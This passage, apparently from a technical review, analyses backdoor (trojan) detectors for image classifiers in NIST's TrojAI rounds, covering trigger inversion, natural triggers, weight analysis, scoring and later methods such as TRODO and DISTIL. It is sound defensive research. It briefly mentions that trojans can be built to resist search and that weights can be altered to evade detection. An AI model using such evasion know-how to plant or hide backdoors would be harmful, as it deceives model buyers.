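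On Round 3 test models, which included both polygon and filter triggers, TAD had an ROC-AUC of 0.91. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, later reported 0.95 for a revised version on 75 Round 3 models with polygon triggers and 75 clean ones. The revised version tried four positions instead of one, because moving the polygon proved harmless only within certain areas of the picture.

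This crude method could work because Round 3 models reacted to many patches besides the real trigger. The colour and location conditions that NIST introduced in Round 4 probably make it less effective.

### Patches that fool clean models

Most of TAD's errors on the Round 3 holdout models were clean models it labeled as trojaned. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish these models' responses from those of trojaned models, and suspected that the clean models had "natural" trojans. Other teams had the same trouble.

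A natural trigger is a patch that flips a model's answer even though nobody planted a trojan. Liu and colleagues describe one in a clean model that classifies everyday photographs. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels, showing what looked like the eye and beak of a junco, made the model classify 78% of its hummingbird pictures as juncos. Similar confusion also occurred with the fictional road signs. In one clean Round 2 model, two classes were both blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre, and the trigger ABS found was nearly a copy of that symbol.

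Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in Round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. A detector can avoid many of these by considering only very small patches, but it then misses the larger polygons. ABS raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 models when Liu and colleagues let it search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest real triggers. The problem eased in Round 3, whose adversarially trained models were harder to fool. It was worst in Round 4, because NIST supplied only two to five clean pictures per class instead of 10 to 20, and a meaningless patch that works on three pictures is easier to find than one that works on 20.

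To distinguish trojans from natural similarities between signs, K-Arm runs the search in both directions. If two signs are nearly alike, a small patch will make the model mistake either one for the other, whereas a planted trojan usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore gives priority to pairs where one direction needs a much smaller patch than the other. This check raised its ROC-AUC on polygon triggers from 0.76 to 0.89 in Round 2, and by 0.11 and 0.10 in the next two rounds.

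Ex-Ray, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes its comparison inside the network. It takes a patch that another scanner has found, one that turns source class V into target class T, and asks whether the patch merely carries the ordinary difference between V and T. It works in four steps:

1. Run clean pictures of V and T through the model up to one of its later layers, where each picture has become a list of feature values.
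2. Find the smallest set of features that separates the classes. Swapping these values between a V picture and a T picture must make the model call the V picture T, and the T picture V.
3. Find the smallest such set again, this time between V pictures with the patch and the same pictures without it.
4. Compare the two sets. If they overlap heavily, the patch is natural.

Suppose a model tells two octagons apart by their central symbol. Ex-Ray dismisses a patch that works by changing that same feature, but treats a purple polygon as planted if it acts through features the model doesn't use to distinguish the octagons. When the features the patch changes overlap only slightly with those that distinguish the octagons, Ex-Ray also tests whether each set can substitute for the other. A model counts as clean if every patch found in it is natural.

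With ABS as the scanner, Liu and colleagues obtained these results for polygon triggers on the training models:

| Round | False alarms before → after | Trojans found before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 71% → 88% |
| 3 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 70% → 87% |
| 4 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 44% → 86% |

The gains in accuracy look larger than they are because clean models heavily outnumbered trojaned ones in these tests. In Round 4, a detector that called every model clean would have scored 78%. With clean and trojaned models weighted equally, accuracy rose from 76% to 84% in Round 2 and from 63% to 81% in Round 4. That is still a clear improvement, but in Round 2 Ex-Ray also dismissed 56 real trojans that ABS had found.

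Ex-Ray also raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse in Round 2 by about 25 percentage points, to just over 70%. It added only two points to an SRI scanner that already used a classifier trained on labelled models. That classifier had given 17 false alarms on 158 clean models, so Ex-Ray had few to remove.

Some of Ex-Ray's mistakes follow from its design. In one trojaned model, the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the planted polygon happened to be red, so Ex-Ray mistook it for the natural difference between the signs. NIST chose polygon colours at random, so such coincidences were bound to occur occasionally. Ex-Ray made the opposite error with two signs so similar that almost any small change, including patches that resembled neither sign, made the model misclassify them.

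Researchers disagree about whether a natural trigger should count as a false alarm. Reese and colleagues trace such weaknesses to shortcuts that a model learns from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and warn that an attacker may be able to exploit them just like planted triggers. A buyer worried about stickers on road signs might therefore want to know about both. Liu and colleagues argue that some confusion between similar classes is inevitable, that the model's maker is not to blame for it, and that it calls for a different remedy. They retrained five clean and five trojaned models to ignore the patches found in them. Afterwards, the smallest working patch had grown from 19 pixels to 97 on average in the trojaned models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. Ten small models are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the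 idea that planted triggers are easier to remove. In TrojAI, natural triggers counted as false alarms, because NIST scored a model as trojaned only if NIST itself had planted the trojan.

### Reading the weights instead

Reese and colleagues also report that some trojans can be made to resist gradient-based search, so a search that finds nothing does not prove a model is clean. Weight analysis does not search for the trigger. It checks the model's weights for traces of poisoned training, and it needs no pictures or guess about the trigger.

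A typical detector of this kind summarises each layer by the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of its weights, often with a histogram and some measures of the layer's structure. It feeds these numbers to a classifier trained on many labelled models. Training the classifier takes work, but it can then check a new model with a single quick calculation, whereas trigger inversion has to start afresh for each model.

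One version, from a team at the University of California San Diego, is particularly suited to global triggers. The model must assign any sign with a polygon on it to the trigger's target class, along with that class's own sign, so the class's row of weights in the last layer tends to contain more large positive values. The detector adds up each row, then divides the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. With sums of 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.4 and 14.0, the gap is 3.6 and the range is 4.2. The ratio is 0.86, which is high enough to make the last class suspicious.

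The main requirement is many labelled models that resemble the one under test. TrojAI provided about a thousand per round in the early image rounds, but an ordinary buyer would have to train them. Models trained from scratch, as in Round 1, are harder to compare because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the tenth neuron of one model need not correspond to the tenth of another. In tests outside TrojAI, sorting the weights before comparing them raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that classify handwritten digits. On Round 11's ResNet models, however, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80, presumably because their neurons already lined up and sorting disrupted that alignment.

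A detector that works well in one setting can fail in another. A linear classifier of model weights scored 0.99 in Round 11 but only 0.52 in Round 13, where the best other method reached 0.93. Reese and colleagues add that the traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex models, that compressing a model can hide or imitate them, and that an attacker can alter the weights to avoid detection.

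Weight analysis also gives only a probability that a model is trojaned. Trigger inversion can produce a patch that anyone can paste onto a picture to see what the model does, which gives a buyer better evidence for confronting a supplier. Reese and colleagues suggest that future work combine the two, using weight analysis to screen models quickly and trigger inversion to verify the suspicious ones.

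## How well the detectors did

To pass a round, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the score of a detector that always outputs a probability of 0.5. A detector with the same confidence in every answer has to be right about 89% of the time to pass, and its confidence has to be close to that accuracy.

A detector that classifies 90 of 100 models correctly can pass or fail with the same ten mistakes, depending on how confident its outputs are. If it outputs 0.99 for every model it classifies as trojaned and 0.01 for every model it classifies as clean, the penalty is 0.01 for each correct answer and 4.6 for each mistake. The average is 0.47, so it fails. If it outputs 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the penalties are 0.105 and 2.3, and the average is 0.325, so it passes. A single output of 0.9999 for a clean model would add 0.09 to the average over 100 models, and an output of exactly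 1 would in theory make the score infinite.

Teams therefore learned to clip their probabilities, for example by raising any below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowering any above 0.9 to 0.9. Reese and colleagues recall that the early detectors were often on the right side of 0.5 but poorly calibrated, and that teams spent a lot of time correcting this. These corrections did not help them find trojans. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main score because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. However, a buyer with a single model has no others to rank it against, and so still needs a reliable probability or a cut-off.

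### Leaderboard results

When Round 1 closed, NIST ran the five submissions that had passed on the test set against the 100 holdout models:

| Team | Cross-entropy (95% margin) | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| IceTorch | 0.225 (± 0.098) | 0.971 |
| IceTorch, another submission | 0.233 (± 0.083) | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 (± 0.117) | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 (± 0.123) | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 (± 0.127) | 0.895 |

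Two of the four teams missed the pass mark this time. Because the other two passed, NIST concluded that the participants collectively had not overfitted to the test set. The margins of error are too wide to show much about individual teams. Perspecta's true average could be above the pass mark, and the true averages of the two teams that missed it could be below. Only IceTorch's average was clearly on one side of the mark. Results were also likely to get somewhat worse because NIST had picked these submissions for their good test scores.

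NIST found that architecture, polygon size and trigger fraction did not predict difficulty in Round 1, but it based this on plots of one factor at a time, which can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, a small polygon might be hard to find only when the attacker has also poisoned few images.

For Rounds 2 to 4, the most complete scores come from a group at Purdue and Rutgers universities that competed under the contractor Perspecta. Liu, the lead author of *EX-RAY*, published the group's competition code, and the notes kept with it give the scores of one submission per round:

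| Round | Test: cross-entropy / ROC-AUC | Holdout: cross-entropy / ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.32 / 0.89 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.32 / 0.90 | 0.31 / 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.32 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 |

The Round 1 entry matches NIST's holdout results, including the time of submission, which is some reason to trust the other entries. These may not be the best scores anyone achieved, but Shen and colleagues, from the same group, report that K-Arm was at the top of the leaderboard when they submitted their paper during Round 4. The group's scores stayed almost level as the triggers became more varied, although its Round 2 detector missed the pass mark on the holdout models.

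That Round 2 submission dates from 25 October 2020. Four days later NIST moved the leaderboard on to Round 3, ahead of the December date in that dataset's name. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, attributed the move to the progress so far and to concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data. Liu and colleagues' later estimate of how many clean Round 2 models had natural triggers suggests that the concern was justified. The new test set was twice as large, but NIST raised the time limit only from 24 hours to 36, so the average time available per model fell from ten minutes to seven and a half.

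For the later image rounds, Reese and colleagues give averages for the detectors they judged good enough to analyse, generally those with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an ROC-AUC of at least 0.85. In Round 11, 96 detectors from six teams qualified, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.92. The strongest team, PL-GIFT, averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.96 and a cross-entropy of 0.26. In Round 10, the first on object detection, 70 detectors from ten teams qualified, and the Purdue–Rutgers group led with an average ROC-AUC of 0.95 and cross-entropy of 0.23.

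Round 13 was much harder. Only the Purdue–Rutgers group met the standard, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.90 over ten detectors. The next best teams, from SRI and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), averaged 0.76 and 0.72.

### Detectors on other rounds' models

In *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, NIST cautions that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not measure a detector's general quality. To see how much this mattered, Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. The table sorts their descriptions of the leading teams' results into five grades, from good to poor.

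| Detectors from | Team | On Round 2 models | On Round 3 models | On Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Weak | Poor |
| Round 2 | SRI | Good | Weak | Weak |
| Round 3 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good for several | Good | Poor |
| Round 3 | SRI | Weak | Fairly good | Weak |
| Round 3 | ARM–UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Round 4 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good for some | Fair for some | Good |
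| Round 4 | SRI | Poor | Poor | Good |

Reese and colleagues count it as a success for the programme that the Purdue–Rutgers detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round. But these detectors improved on rounds whose models the group had already been able to study. No team had a detector that did well on a later round. A buyer needs a detector that does, because an attacker can use a kind of trojan that the detector's designers have never seen.

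Detectors transferred poorly even from Round 2 to Round 3, although the triggers were of the same kinds and the main change was adversarial training. Part of the drop may come from how Reese and colleagues measured transfer. They used cross-entropy, so a detector whose probabilities were tuned to one round could score badly on another even if it still ranked the models fairly well.

They also looked for overfitting within Round 4 by comparing each detector's scores on the training, test and holdout models. The Purdue–Rutgers group's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden test and holdout models. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. The last submission from SRI's main team showed the same trade-off. A second SRI team, working with Stony Brook University, made many submissions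 without getting close to the pass mark.

Detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, so there was some overfitting to the public data. They did not do markedly better on the test set than on the holdout set. Teams could have gradually tuned their detectors to the test models by submitting roughly every 12 hours, but there is no sign in this comparison that they did so to any great extent.

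### Which trojans were hard to detect

Reese and colleagues also studied which properties of a model made detectors fail. They treated each detector as a black box and recorded whether it was right about each hidden model it had examined, along with the model's architecture, number of classes, trigger fraction and other known properties. They then trained a decision tree to predict from these properties whether the detector would be right. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions, such as whether the model has more than 15 classes, so it is much easier to study than the detector itself.

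The researchers measured each property's influence with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the factors behind it. Suppose a tree predicts that a detector will be right 85% of the time in general but only 70% of the time on a particular model. The Shapley values might attribute nine points of that 15-point drop to the trigger fraction, four to the number of classes and two to the weather in the pictures. The average absolute Shapley value over all the models shows how much a property matters, but not whether a high value of that property makes detection easier or harder.

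The trees reproduced the detectors' successes and failures with F1 scores of 95% to 97% in the image rounds. F1 combines the share of a tree's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. These scores are less impressive than they look because most of the detectors' answers were correct. If a detector is right on 85% of models and a correct answer counts as the positive case, a tree that always predicts success has an F1 of 92%.

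The Round 4 analysis covered ten Purdue–Rutgers detectors and four from SRI. Architecture changed their accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. The trigger fraction had one of the largest effects, at 8.4 points, but Reese and colleagues contradict themselves about its direction. They write in their discussion of the results that detection becomes harder as the trigger appears in more of the training data, but in their conclusion on the same round they list lower trigger fractions among the features that made trojans hard to detect. They had to work out the directions of the effects separately from the Shapley values, which may explain the contradiction.

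The version in their conclusion has some theoretical support. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proved for two simple kinds of network that sensitivity to small input changes grows at least in proportion to the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. A heavily poisoned model should then be easier to detect. But the networks in Round 4 were far more complex, so the proof doesn't settle the question.

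The clearest result about polygons comes from Round 11, where detection accuracy fell by more than 20% when a poisoned model had no filter triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that polygons and localised filters were harder to detect than filters applied to the whole image. This is surprising, since the usual patch search is poorly suited to whole-image filters. One possible reason is that several teams were by then also using detectors that analyse a model's weights, where a filter that recolours every pixel may leave more widespread traces.

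The Round 11 detectors were also less accurate on models with fewer than 15 classes (76%) than on the rest (87%). Architecture made little difference on average, but it mattered a good deal for some teams. The detector from a group working with Indiana University correctly classified 95% of ResNet50 models, 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNets. The number of triggers made almost no difference to accuracy.

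Some of these findings conflict with Round 4. In that round, detection was poorer for models that were less accurate on poisoned images and for models with low probabilities of fog and rain. In Round 11, both relationships reversed. Reese and colleagues give more weight to Round 11 because NIST had balanced that round's data more carefully.

Another contradiction, in Round 10, concerns trigger size. Reese and colleagues write that bigger triggers tend to make identification easy, but in their table the detectors were right 89% of the time when the largest trigger covered less than 6% of the object and only 78% when it covered more. The figures deserve more trust than the sentence, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The result for small triggers rests on 770 answers from 70 detectors, so it covers only 11 models. The stated margin of about two points treats all 770 answers as independent.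 If the detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same models, the true margin could be as wide as 18 points.

In Round 10, detection accuracy depended more on what the trigger did. Detectors were right on 67% of models whose trigger changed an object's label and 89% of all other models, including clean ones.

In Round 13, no trigger property except the class involved shifted the accuracy of the leading Purdue–Rutgers detectors by more than two percentage points. To see where weaker detectors struggled, Reese and colleagues lowered their entry standard and added three from ICSI and two from SRI. Polygons with few sides and grey polygons had a particularly strong effect on ICSI's detectors, while SRI's were steadier when the polygons had a texture. Both teams' detectors were more sensitive when triggers could be very small. These differences suggest that the weaker methods depended on particular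 features of a polygon, but the evidence comes from only five detectors.

In Round 13, detection was again poorer for models with fewer classes, at 73% for those with fewer than six and 83% for the rest. The finding is more credible because it appeared in two well-separated rounds with different tasks.

Reese and colleagues based their whole analysis on results for about 300 models, out of the roughly 900 million they calculate could be made by combining the properties they studied in Round 4. A small sample can still be informative if it is well balanced, but this one had to cover more than 30 properties, several of which NIST had left to chance. Filling the gaps would have taken a lot of computing time, since training one of the simpler image models took five to ten hours on a powerful graphics processor. Reese and colleagues also tried running older detectors on the Round 11 models to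 see whether the methods had improved since Round 4, but the detectors could not load the models because the PyTorch software had changed in the meantime.

### Later tests on the same models

Researchers have continued to use the TrojAI models to test new detectors. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues propose TRODO, which looks for trojans without trying to reconstruct a trigger. It takes pictures that belong to none of the model's classes, such as heavily distorted road signs, and alters them slightly to make the model as confident as possible in any class. If the model's confidence rises unusually far, TRODO reports a trojan. The idea is that poisoning causes the model to mistake some unfamiliar pictures for familiar ones.

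*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) also uses trigger inversion, but it searches with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. At each step, DISTIL steers the picture towards something the suspect model assigns to the target class and not to the source class. It also adds random noise to discourage fragile patterns that work only if every pixel is exactly right. Finally, it adds the result to clean pictures and measures how far the suspect model's outputs shift.

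Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues compared 12 detectors on the TrojAI image rounds. The table gives the accuracy of five of them, in per cent. About half the models were trojaned, so guessing would score about 50.

| Detector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72.1 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 58.6 | 52.9 |
| ABS | 68.5 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
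| K-Arm | 90.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 61.7 |
| TRODO | 85.7 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 82.8 | 61.3 |
| DISTIL | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |

K-Arm, published in 2021, still had the best result on the plain polygons of Round 1. Its search for a small patch fits those triggers well, and DISTIL's more flexible search has no advantage there. In Round 11, DISTIL was the only one of the 12 detectors to score above 62%. When Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues removed DISTIL's diffusion model and searched pixel by pixel, accuracy fell from 80% to 57% in Round 11, but only from 83% to 73% in Round 1.

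The detectors that Reese and colleagues analysed were right on about 85% of the Round 11 models, somewhat more than DISTIL. But these detectors had to pass a quality threshold to be included, and their designers could train them on 288 labelled models from the same round. DISTIL used labelled models only to choose its settings. With fixed settings instead, it scored 73%.

DISTIL is also slow when there are many classes, because it tries every pair of source and target classes. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues report an average of about four minutes per model in Round 1 and more than 14 hours in Round 11. A faster version, which tries only one source class for each target, took about 12 minutes per model in Round 11, with 76% accuracy. TRODO took two to three minutes per model in Rounds 1 to 4 and about 16 minutes in Round 11.

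Small differences between these scores mean little. The TRODO and DISTIL papers share a lead author and many of the same comparisons, yet ABS has an accuracy of 76% on Round 4 in one and 54% in the other. K-Arm scores 79% on Round 3 and 82% on Round 4 in the TRODO paper, and almost exactly the reverse in the DISTIL paper. The supplement to the DISTIL paper also repeats the method's accuracy figures but labels them ROC-AUC. The two measures are unlikely to match to the decimal in every round, so one of the labels is probably wrong.
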